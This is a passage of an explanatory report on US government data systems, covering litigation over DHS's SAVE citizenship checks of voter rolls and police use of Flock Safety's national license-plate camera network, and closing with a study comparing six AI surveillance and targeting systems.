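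The harm from wrongly flagging a voter depends on what the state does next. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center concluded SAVE is valuable as a first screen but performs poorly as the sole judge of citizenship. The clerk in Boone County used it as a screen when she compared the list with her own paperwork. DHS's agreement with the states requires them to verify further and provide notice and a hearing or other due process before removing anyone. But a voter who misses a letter can still lose their registration, as Bismillah Bee lost her ration card when nobody checked a software match.

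### League of Women Voters v. DHS

The League and EPIC sued in September 2025. In November, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the federal district court in Washington declined to suspend the new SAVE because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. States kept using it to check their voter rolls for another seven months.

On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled for the League and set the new system aside. She held that it violated the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers and related records, as well as the Privacy Act's limits on sharing and its requirement of public notice. She also held that the agencies had acted arbitrarily by relying on citizenship data they knew to be unreliable. Internal DHS documents from July and September 2025 had described the change as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. DHS did not publish its notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of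 Records*, until October 31, more than five months after the launch. Sooknanan also cited a passage in the 1988 matching law stating that nothing in the law authorized a national data bank linking agencies' records on individuals.

Another court soon issued an order with the opposite effect. Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio had sued DHS because the old SAVE could not resolve most of their queries. DHS settled in November 2025 and promised to keep the Social Security and bulk searches. In July 2026 a federal judge in Florida enforced that settlement over the government's objection, so DHS restored some of the features for those four states while keeping them off for everyone else.

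On September 4 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused by two votes to one to suspend Sooknanan's ruling. The majority relied largely on a procedural mistake by the government, which had waited until after it lost to argue that the new SAVE complied with the Social Security Act's confidentiality rule. That rule covers records that officials obtain or maintain under laws passed since October 1990, and the government now said the SSA collects Social Security numbers under an older law. The majority would not grant emergency relief based on an argument that no court had properly examined, and it also did not find the argument strong enough.

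### How Section 1373 overrode the privacy laws

Three weeks later, on September 25, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the new SAVE resume while the appeal continues. In an unsigned opinion, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), the majority agreed that the League could sue, since a Louisiana member with an outdated Social Security record would probably have had to prove her citizenship. But they expected the League to lose because of Section 1373, part of a 1996 immigration law.

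Section 1373 bars governments and officials from restricting the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status with DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of federal, state or local law. It also requires DHS to answer when a state or local agency asks about someone's status.

The majority reasoned that if nobody may stop the SSA from sending citizenship information to DHS, Congress must have authorized DHS to ask for and receive it. Otherwise, an SSA official who received such a request would break Section 1373 by refusing and the privacy laws by agreeing. The justices thought it unlikely that Congress meant to put officials in that position. They also read DHS's duty to answer states as a sign that Congress pictured a system like the new SAVE.

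Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, writing for the three dissenters, answered that Section 1373 restrains people and agencies, not other laws. She argued that when the Social Security Act forbids a disclosure, Congress has imposed the restriction, rather than any "entity" or "official". The majority called this distinction "illusory", reasoning that a law restricts an exchange only when an official invokes it to refuse a request.

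Both readings have a weakness. Under Jackson's reading, the word "notwithstanding" has little effect on other federal laws, although it would still stop a city from ordering its staff not to talk to immigration officers, a common dispute in the 1990s. The majority's reading explains why the SSA may send a citizenship code, but it is less clear why DHS should also receive and keep a full Social Security number, which does not reveal citizenship.

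The two sides also disagreed about who would be harmed in the meantime. The majority thought the government would, because it could not use its preferred system to answer states before the midterm elections. Jackson replied that burdening or disenfranchising even a few lawful voters was worse, according to Stella's *Jackson blasts Supreme Court decision reviving Trump voter-purge database* in Democracy Docket, a news site that campaigns on voting rights.

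The Court has not finally decided whether the new SAVE is lawful. If its reading stands, the effect on other files will depend on what counts as information "regarding" citizenship. The federal appeals court in California held in 2019 that the phrase covers a person's legal status but not details such as an address. The Justice Department argues that the word "regarding" makes the phrase broader. A broad enough reading could give DHS access to many confidential files under a single clause of an immigration law.

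### The Justice Department, citizen lists and the November election

States choose whether to upload their voter rolls to SAVE, but the Justice Department has also demanded the rolls directly, including details that states normally withhold, such as driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers. Some states complied, and the department sued many of those that refused. A federal judge dismissed its suit against California in January 2026. In October a court ruled against the department's own checks of voter rolls. A separate suit seeks to have copies of state voter records deleted, which a ruling against the checks does not do by itself.

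The administration also planned to list citizens without relying on the states' cooperation. In March 2026 Trump ordered DHS and the SSA to use Social Security, naturalization and SAVE records to list the adult citizens living in each state, and to send each list to that state's election officials. Such lists would amount to a central register of citizens. The same order restricted voting by mail, and The Emancipator (2026) reports that civil rights groups sued over those restrictions.

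On August 24 the Supreme Court lifted an injunction that a group of states had won against the order. The Campaign Legal Center's *SCOTUS Order Granting Stay of States' Injunction* (2026) explains that the Court did so because the agencies had not yet issued final rules when the lower court acted, and that it did not decide whether the order was lawful. A nationwide injunction in another case still blocked the Postal Service's rule, according to a League statement in the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026).

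The September decision on SAVE came 39 days before the November 3 election. Federal law forbids systematic removals from the voter rolls within 90 days of a federal election. The government argues that this ban does not protect noncitizens, who were never eligible to register. Appeals courts are split on the question, and the Supreme Court is due to settle it. According to News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026), the search for noncitizens had not produced purges large enough to matter much by five weeks before the election, and experts expected the decision to have little immediate effect. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Richer (2026) also expected little effect on how elections run and perhaps a small improvement in the rolls.

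SAVE flagged an average of about 1,100 people per state, so even if every state had removed everyone on its list, the removals could have changed the outcome only in an extremely close race. A list of suspected noncitizens could do more damage after an election by giving the losing side grounds to dispute the result, as the group behind the "Voter Data Agreement" hoped to do.

### How much protection state refusal gives

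State officials, whom the president cannot dismiss, can refuse to hand over their voter rolls. Refusal hinders SAVE because its bulk search needs a list of voters. By October 1, 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed agreements to use SAVE for voter checks, while no offices in the other 21 states had done so.

The administration has ways to penalize states that refuse to share their voter rolls. New Jersey Globe's *Supreme Court lets Trump advance mail-ballot restrictions over Jackson’s dissent* describes the possibility that the Postal Service could refuse to deliver mail ballots in states, such as New Jersey, that had withheld their full rolls from the Justice Department. A governor who withheld the rolls to protect voters' data would then risk those voters' mail ballots not being delivered.

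Federal officials may also be able to get around a state's refusal. According to a letter from Senator Padilla's office (2026) to California's attorney general, a whistleblower alleged in September 2026 that USCIS managers had moved fraud investigators to an "Unlawful Voter Initiative" and told them to look people up on California's voter registration website, which is meant for the voters themselves. The investigators allegedly had to examine 40 people a day, or about 12 minutes each, and faced pressure to enter law enforcement records against people on doubtful evidence. These allegations are unproven. If they are true, California's refusal forced the federal government to look people up one at a time, which is a real obstacle when people do the searching. An AI agent that could use the website would remove most of that obstacle.

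Refusing to upload a voter roll protects only the refusing state's residents, and many states want the checks. Florida and its allies went to court to get them. A state can later stop uploading its roll, but that does not retrieve the full Social Security numbers DHS has already received. Withholding a roll mainly conceals who has registered, and it does so only partly, since most states let political campaigns obtain a version without the ID numbers. It does not hide anyone's citizenship, because the SSA and DHS already hold those records.

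A state that stays out of SAVE also gives up a quick way to find dead people and the occasional noncitizen on its voter rolls. It could get most of that benefit with much less data sharing if the SSA returned only a yes or no on citizenship and a notice of any death, and DHS deleted each query after passing on the answer. States cannot arrange this on their own, because DHS and the SSA decide what data they share with each other.

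## United States: license plate cameras owned locally and searched nationally

License plate records start out under much more local control than Social Security files. A town council or police chief decides whether to install cameras, and the town owns the records. In May 2025, a sheriff's sergeant in Texas searched records from more than 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in Illinois, for a woman who had ended a pregnancy. Illinois law forbids such searches. The records belonged to thousands of owners, but one company, Flock Safety of Atlanta, stored them and ran the software.

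### How one search reaches other towns

A Flock camera on a roadside pole photographs every passing vehicle. Software turns the plate into text, records the make, color and distinguishing marks, compares the plate with "hot lists" of stolen cars, missing people and suspects, and alerts the police if it finds a match. According to Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, about 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 police agencies are customers, and volunteers who map the cameras estimate there are over 100,000. Flock puts the rate of inaccurate alerts at nine in a million. The magazine could not verify this figure, and a security consultant told it that the cameras are fairly ordinary and depend heavily on light and weather.

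Customers lease the cameras and own the data, but the data goes to a database that Flock manages. Storage is therefore centralized, but control is federated because each customer decides who else may search its records. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a police department can share with one other department, with every department within a certain distance, with its whole state, or with nobody. It can also join National Lookup, whose members can search one another's cameras for a complete plate number. A department must share its own data to search nationally.

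Suppose a detective in Ohio is looking for a stolen truck. She enters the plate number and a reason, and the software searches the records of every camera owner in National Lookup. Within moments, she has a list of where and when cameras recorded the plate. Nobody in the other towns has to approve the search, but each town's audit log records it along with her reason, and staff there can read the entry afterward.

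Businesses and homeowners' associations also own Flock cameras and can let police search them. Flock says these private customers never get access to police data.

### Searching by description

National Lookup requires a complete plate number, so officers have to know which car they want. FreeForm, an AI search tool announced in February 2025, searches by description, such as "blue SUV with a racing stripe". Later that year, Flock Safety (2025) extended it to other agencies' shared cameras and to people on video, such as a "man in blue hoodie with backpack". Officers can also save a description as an alert and be notified of each new match in real time.

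In August 2025 Flock Safety added Flock Intelligence, which searches records and images together and finds a few dozen relevant pictures in seconds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025). The current version of FreeForm searches plate records and video in one place and can include other companies' cameras. A user quoted in Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* says it can narrow 6,000 results to three cars with one click.

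Police can also use descriptions to single out groups. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that officers' searches have sometimes mentioned a person's race or signs of their political affiliation. These searches typically cover fewer cameras than plate searches, though sometimes many hundreds. A description can lead police to people they had never heard of, such as everyone who drove near a rally with a particular bumper sticker, whereas a plate search follows a car they already have in mind. Flock says moderation tools, access permissions and search histories support responsible use.

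### Searches for immigration enforcement

Much of what the public knows about these searches comes from audit logs released under public records laws. The police department in Danville, Illinois, released a log of searches that officers around the country had run on its cameras. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* found more than 4,000 searches in that log that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Officers had typed reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE WARRANT". ICE had no contract with Flock, so its agents asked local officers to run searches for them.

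Police explained their searches in different ways. Some departments said they had done federal officers an informal favor. Others denied enforcing immigration law even though their officers had typed "immigration" when searching, according to The Barbed Wire's *Texas Police Are Running Constitutionally Questionable AI License Plate Searches for ICE*. Some searches reached cameras owned by Texas school districts. Piedmont Exedra's *ICE taps into school security cameras to aid Trump's immigration crackdown* (2026) reports that several police leaders confirmed they had run those searches to help the Department of Homeland Security, one of them "without hesitation".

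Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that each community should decide whether to help federal agencies, since some states require or welcome such help and others forbid it. But when a Texas officer searches records from a camera in Illinois, two communities have made opposite decisions about the same records.

Hot lists let police look for immigrants without running a search. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) explains that many agencies let Flock compare every passing plate with the FBI's hot lists, one of which targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. The comparison is automatic, so no officer has to type a reason.

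### Searches connected with protests

EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies logged between December 2024 and October 2025. It found that more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches related to protests, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. Tulsa police ran at least 38 such searches. After a "No Kings" march against the Trump administration in June 2025, police in Tempe, Arizona, searched 425 camera networks, apparently for any red vehicle on the road in a certain period.

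Some of the searches had a good reason. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 searches while following up on a tip that someone planned to harm protesters. Border Patrol ran seven on a driver who had made a rude gesture at its vehicles and then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard. The agency logged the reason as "assault on agent", and prosecutors charged the driver. In most cases, though, officers named no crime.

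EFF found hundreds of searches, out of 12 million, whose stated reason mentioned a protest. Flock Safety's *Does Flock Enable Mass Surveillance?* argues that "mass surveillance" requires evidence of widespread, indiscriminate monitoring of lawful activity, which a few hundred searches do not provide. However, EFF could not count protest-related searches that were logged under other reasons. About 20% of the searches it reviewed had vague reasons such as "investigation" or "suspect". If that share holds for all 12 million, the logs do not show what about 2.4 million searches were for.

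### The Texas abortion search

On May 9, 2025, a man in Johnson County, Texas, told the sheriff's office that his partner had ended her pregnancy with pills. A sergeant then ran two searches for her car and typed the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The first covered a week of data from 17,684 cameras, and the second a month of data from 83,345 cameras in 6,809 networks.

Sheriff Adam King and Flock said the police were trying to help her. EFF later obtained police and court records that contradict much of their account.

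| | The sheriff's and Flock's account | The records |
|---|---|---|
| Who contacted the police | Family members afraid she would bleed to death | Her partner, more than two weeks after the abortion |
| Type of case | A search for a missing person | A "death investigation" of a fetus |
| Whether she was a suspect | Never under criminal investigation | Deputies asked prosecutors whether they could charge her, and learned that Texas law did not allow it |

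The sergeant partly supported the sheriff's version in a report written almost a month later, after the search had become national news. He wrote that colleagues had told him about a large amount of blood and that he feared the woman's partner had hurt her. The lead detective's sworn statement does not mention blood. The woman later told deputies that her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head within an hour of the abortion, and prosecutors charged him over the assault. The sergeant may have been worried about her, but the claim that she was never under investigation is inconsistent with the records.

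### What the network helps to solve

Police credit the cameras with finding missing people and tracking violent suspects, including the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. Flock also cites a $12 million jewelry robbery in Denver and a child sex trafficking case near Detroit that led to seven arrests. In a press release, Flock Safety (2025) said its cameras had helped police in Tulsa and in Cobb County, Georgia, solve every homicide. The company claims to help solve more than 2,200 crimes a week, according to the libertarian magazine Reason.

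EFF's records contain roughly 275,000 searches a week, or about 125 for every crime that Flock counts. This ratio is a poor measure of success, since one case can take many searches. The bigger problem with Flock's figure is that it includes crimes that police might have solved anyway. A change in the crime rate would be more informative, and Flock cites what it calls an independent study, which found that vehicle thefts fell 11% after its cameras began operating.

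Most of Flock's examples began with a specific serious crime. A rule requiring police to justify each search to someone outside their department would probably have allowed nearly all of these searches, though it might have delayed them in an emergency.

### Why consent and stated reasons did not limit searches

Every owner whose cameras the Texas sergeant searched had formally agreed in advance to let thousands of agencies search its data, for reasons it could not foresee. Some owners may not have known they had agreed. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told Security Management that some platforms share data broadly by default, and that one chief had not known his department was in National Lookup. Atstupenas also pointed out that the weakest policy in a network governs all the data in it.

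Departments had an incentive to join because they could not otherwise search nationally. Refusing may not have kept a department's records from other agencies. The ACLU reports that Flock's default contract lets the company itself give those records to other local or federal agencies for "investigative purposes", even when the department lets only its own officers search them.

Requiring officers to enter a reason for each search was an equally weak limit. Estonia's X-Road blocks types of request that the data's owner has not permitted, whereas Flock's software originally accepted almost anything an officer typed as a reason. In May 2026 a Tulsa County sheriff's deputy, Freddie Alaniz, looked up a month of a driver's movements, mainly because her car had California plates. He entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in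 Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026).

Camera owners could have objected to searches they found in the logs, but there were far too many entries to read. The 12 million searches in EFF's data average about 40,000 a day. If a tenth of them included a town's cameras, its log would grow by 4,000 entries a day, and a clerk spending ten seconds on each would need 11 hours to get through them. The clerk would also have no case file to check the stated reason against and no authority over an officer in another state.

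Officers also misused the system for private reasons. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorized use, many for tracking partners, former partners or relatives. Such abuse shows how few obstacles an officer faced, though it has little to do with power concentration.

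### Bans, filters and audits

By April 2026, five states had passed laws on plate readers, according to Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026). These laws had little effect until the software enforced them. Starting in 2024, Illinois banned out-of-state searches related to immigration or abortion. Flock responded by asking outside agencies to promise to comply, but some still searched for the banned purposes. California bans sharing plate data with other states, but 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* found that police agencies there were still doing so.

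After these searches became public in 2025, Flock stopped agencies elsewhere from using the national tool to search cameras in Illinois, California and Virginia, as 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool After ICE and Abortion Searches* reports. A technical block like this works much better than a promise, but an officer inside the state can still run a search as a favor to someone outside it. In August 2025 Flock also removed federal agencies from statewide and national searches, as Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) announced. This change would not have prevented most of the immigration searches in the Danville log, because local police had run them.

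Flock also began to exclude Illinois cameras from any search whose stated reason contained a forbidden term. This stops officers who state a forbidden purpose, but it gives others a reason to write "investigation" instead. If the Texas sergeant had done so, the public might never have learned of his search.

In August 2026 the company announced stricter rules for police customers, most of which become mandatory by January 1, 2027. Officers must enter a case code, except in emergencies. Owners can choose which types of offense outsiders may search their data for. A program called Audit Assistance will look for abnormal searches and lock out the users who made them until someone at the agency has reviewed the searches.

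The case code should discourage officers from looking up former partners, but it would not have stopped the Texas search, which had a real case number. Audit Assistance looks for searches that are unusual for the agency. In Savannah, Georgia, Flock's audit function helped expose police employees who had looked up friends and relatives, and the department fired six people. But if a department routinely runs searches for ICE, another one will look normal. The department's own administrators also review the alerts, so the program offers little protection when they approve of the misuse.

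### Shorter storage and canceled contracts

Flock is also cutting its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. Alaniz's search returned more than 50 sightings over a month. At the same rate, a week of data would have returned about 12. The shorter period limits every user, whatever reason they enter for a search, and agencies cannot hand over deleted records. New Hampshire requires police to delete most plate data within minutes, so they can still get alerts for stolen cars but cannot reconstruct past journeys.

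Customers can choose a longer period, however, and Flock will keep data longer when it is evidence in a case. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* warns that this "Evidence Mode" could preserve many innocent drivers' records if it saves everything a search returns.

Local owners can also leave the network. More than 80 communities have rejected or ended Flock contracts, and the Los Angeles police plan to stop using the system until Flock resolves their concerns. Residents could bring this about at a council meeting, which is much easier than changing a federal database. So far, the departures equal only about 1% of Flock's police customers, and drivers from towns without cameras still pass them in neighboring towns.

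The most effective changes came from Flock, which runs the software for every owner and so could block three states' cameras from national searches. It could restore those searches just as easily. A federal government that gained control of the company, or successfully pressured it, would not have to persuade thousands of towns one at a time.

### The courts disagree about warrants

Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over the cameras, called Flock's changes "window dressing" because police still decide whom to search for. He wants police to be required to get a warrant from a judge first. The legal question is whether looking up a car's past movements is a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Courts have long held that drivers have little privacy on public roads.

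In January 2026 Judge Mark Davis upheld the use of Flock cameras in Norfolk, Virginia. He wrote that such surveillance could at some point become too intrusive, but "not today" in Norfolk, the public broadcaster WHRO (2026) reported. The plaintiffs have appealed.

In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie v. United States* that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of the phone location histories that technology companies hold. On October 1, Judge Sara Hill applied that reasoning to the search in Alaniz's case. She held that plate readers become a constitutional problem when police can catalog someone's movements over a long period and use the results for any purpose. She also excluded from evidence the large amount of methamphetamine found in the car as a result of the search. The law professor Andrew Ferguson said no court had previously required a warrant for any plate database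 search (Smalley 2026, *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*).

Most judges still side with the police. The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a suit against San Jose's cameras. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Lewis described the database as snapshots of cars that happen to pass a camera, and said courts may not speculate about what Flock's system might do in the future. Germany's Constitutional Court, by contrast, took future software into account in its 2023 ruling.

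A warrant rule would probably have stopped the Texas search, at least as a criminal investigation, because the deputies would have had to tell a judge what crime they were investigating. Congress could impose one without waiting for the courts. Republicans introduced at least two bills to restrict plate readers in July 2026, and in the fall Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders proposed banning the readers, according to TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional*.

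### Six surveillance and targeting systems compared

In their June 2026 study, Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems to find out which features help authoritarian practices and whether those features differ between democracies and autocracies. The Flock network is their main example of a fragmented system.

| System | Use | Weakness the study describes |
|---|---|---|
| Flock | Tracking vehicles in the United States | Vague search reasons make audits ineffective |
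| Live facial recognition vans | Finding suspects in Britain | Police operators have wide discretion and no specific law to follow |
| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | In tests, it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens |
| Lavender | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly checked targets for only 20 seconds; the Israeli military says they verify each one against legal criteria |
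| IJOP | Policing in Xinjiang | Arbitrary signs of suspicion led to detention |
| Sfera | Facial recognition in Moscow's metro | Police used a payment system against protesters |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages: the original idea, public justification, purchasing, design, connection to other systems, testing, launch, oversight, safeguards and current state. At each stage they looked for features that supported any of six authoritarian practices, such as weakening oversight, keeping safeguards only for show, and punishing people before they have done anything. They found similar features in democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, although they had expected the features to differ greatly between political systems.

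Under their unusual definition, a system is more centralized the more executive authorities control or influence it and the more data sources it connects. By this measure, IJOP and Sfera are the most centralized and Flock is the most fragmented, even though Flock keeps its customers' plate data in one database. Executive control and the number of connected sources do not always go together, since Flock connects thousands of sources without any government running the whole network.

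Sania and colleagues conclude that both centralized and fragmented systems can serve authoritarian practices. Centralized systems leave few people outside the leadership who can veto a decision, while fragmented ones spread responsibility so widely that nobody clearly has to answer for abuse and no single authority can shut the system down. The Flock searches support the point about responsibility, since the Texas sheriff, the company and 6,809 camera owners each controlled only part of what happened. The study's counterexample is Amsterdam, where one city government owned SlimmeCheck, tested it, found that it performed worse than the existing process, and ended it. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the study's six systems that officials formally dismantled.

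The study does not show that the two designs are equally dangerous. Six cases are too few for general conclusions, and the researchers chose systems already used for surveillance, predictive policing or targeting, so the study cannot measure how often either design stays harmless. They relied on public sources in English, most of which they examined in July and August 2025. Their criticism that Flock cannot detect abuse by its users was fair then, but it predates Audit Assistance.

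They left the study of features that reduce harm to later research. Flock's fragmentation has one such feature, because each owner's log records outsiders' searches. Danville's police could therefore reveal what officers across the country were doing, and Ball State University's log in Indiana exposed 38 searches by Florida's wildlife police (404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*). A single national owner could have refused to release its only log. But Flock controls what all the logs contain, and 404 Media reported that the company severely cut the information in them after a website made them easy for the public to search.
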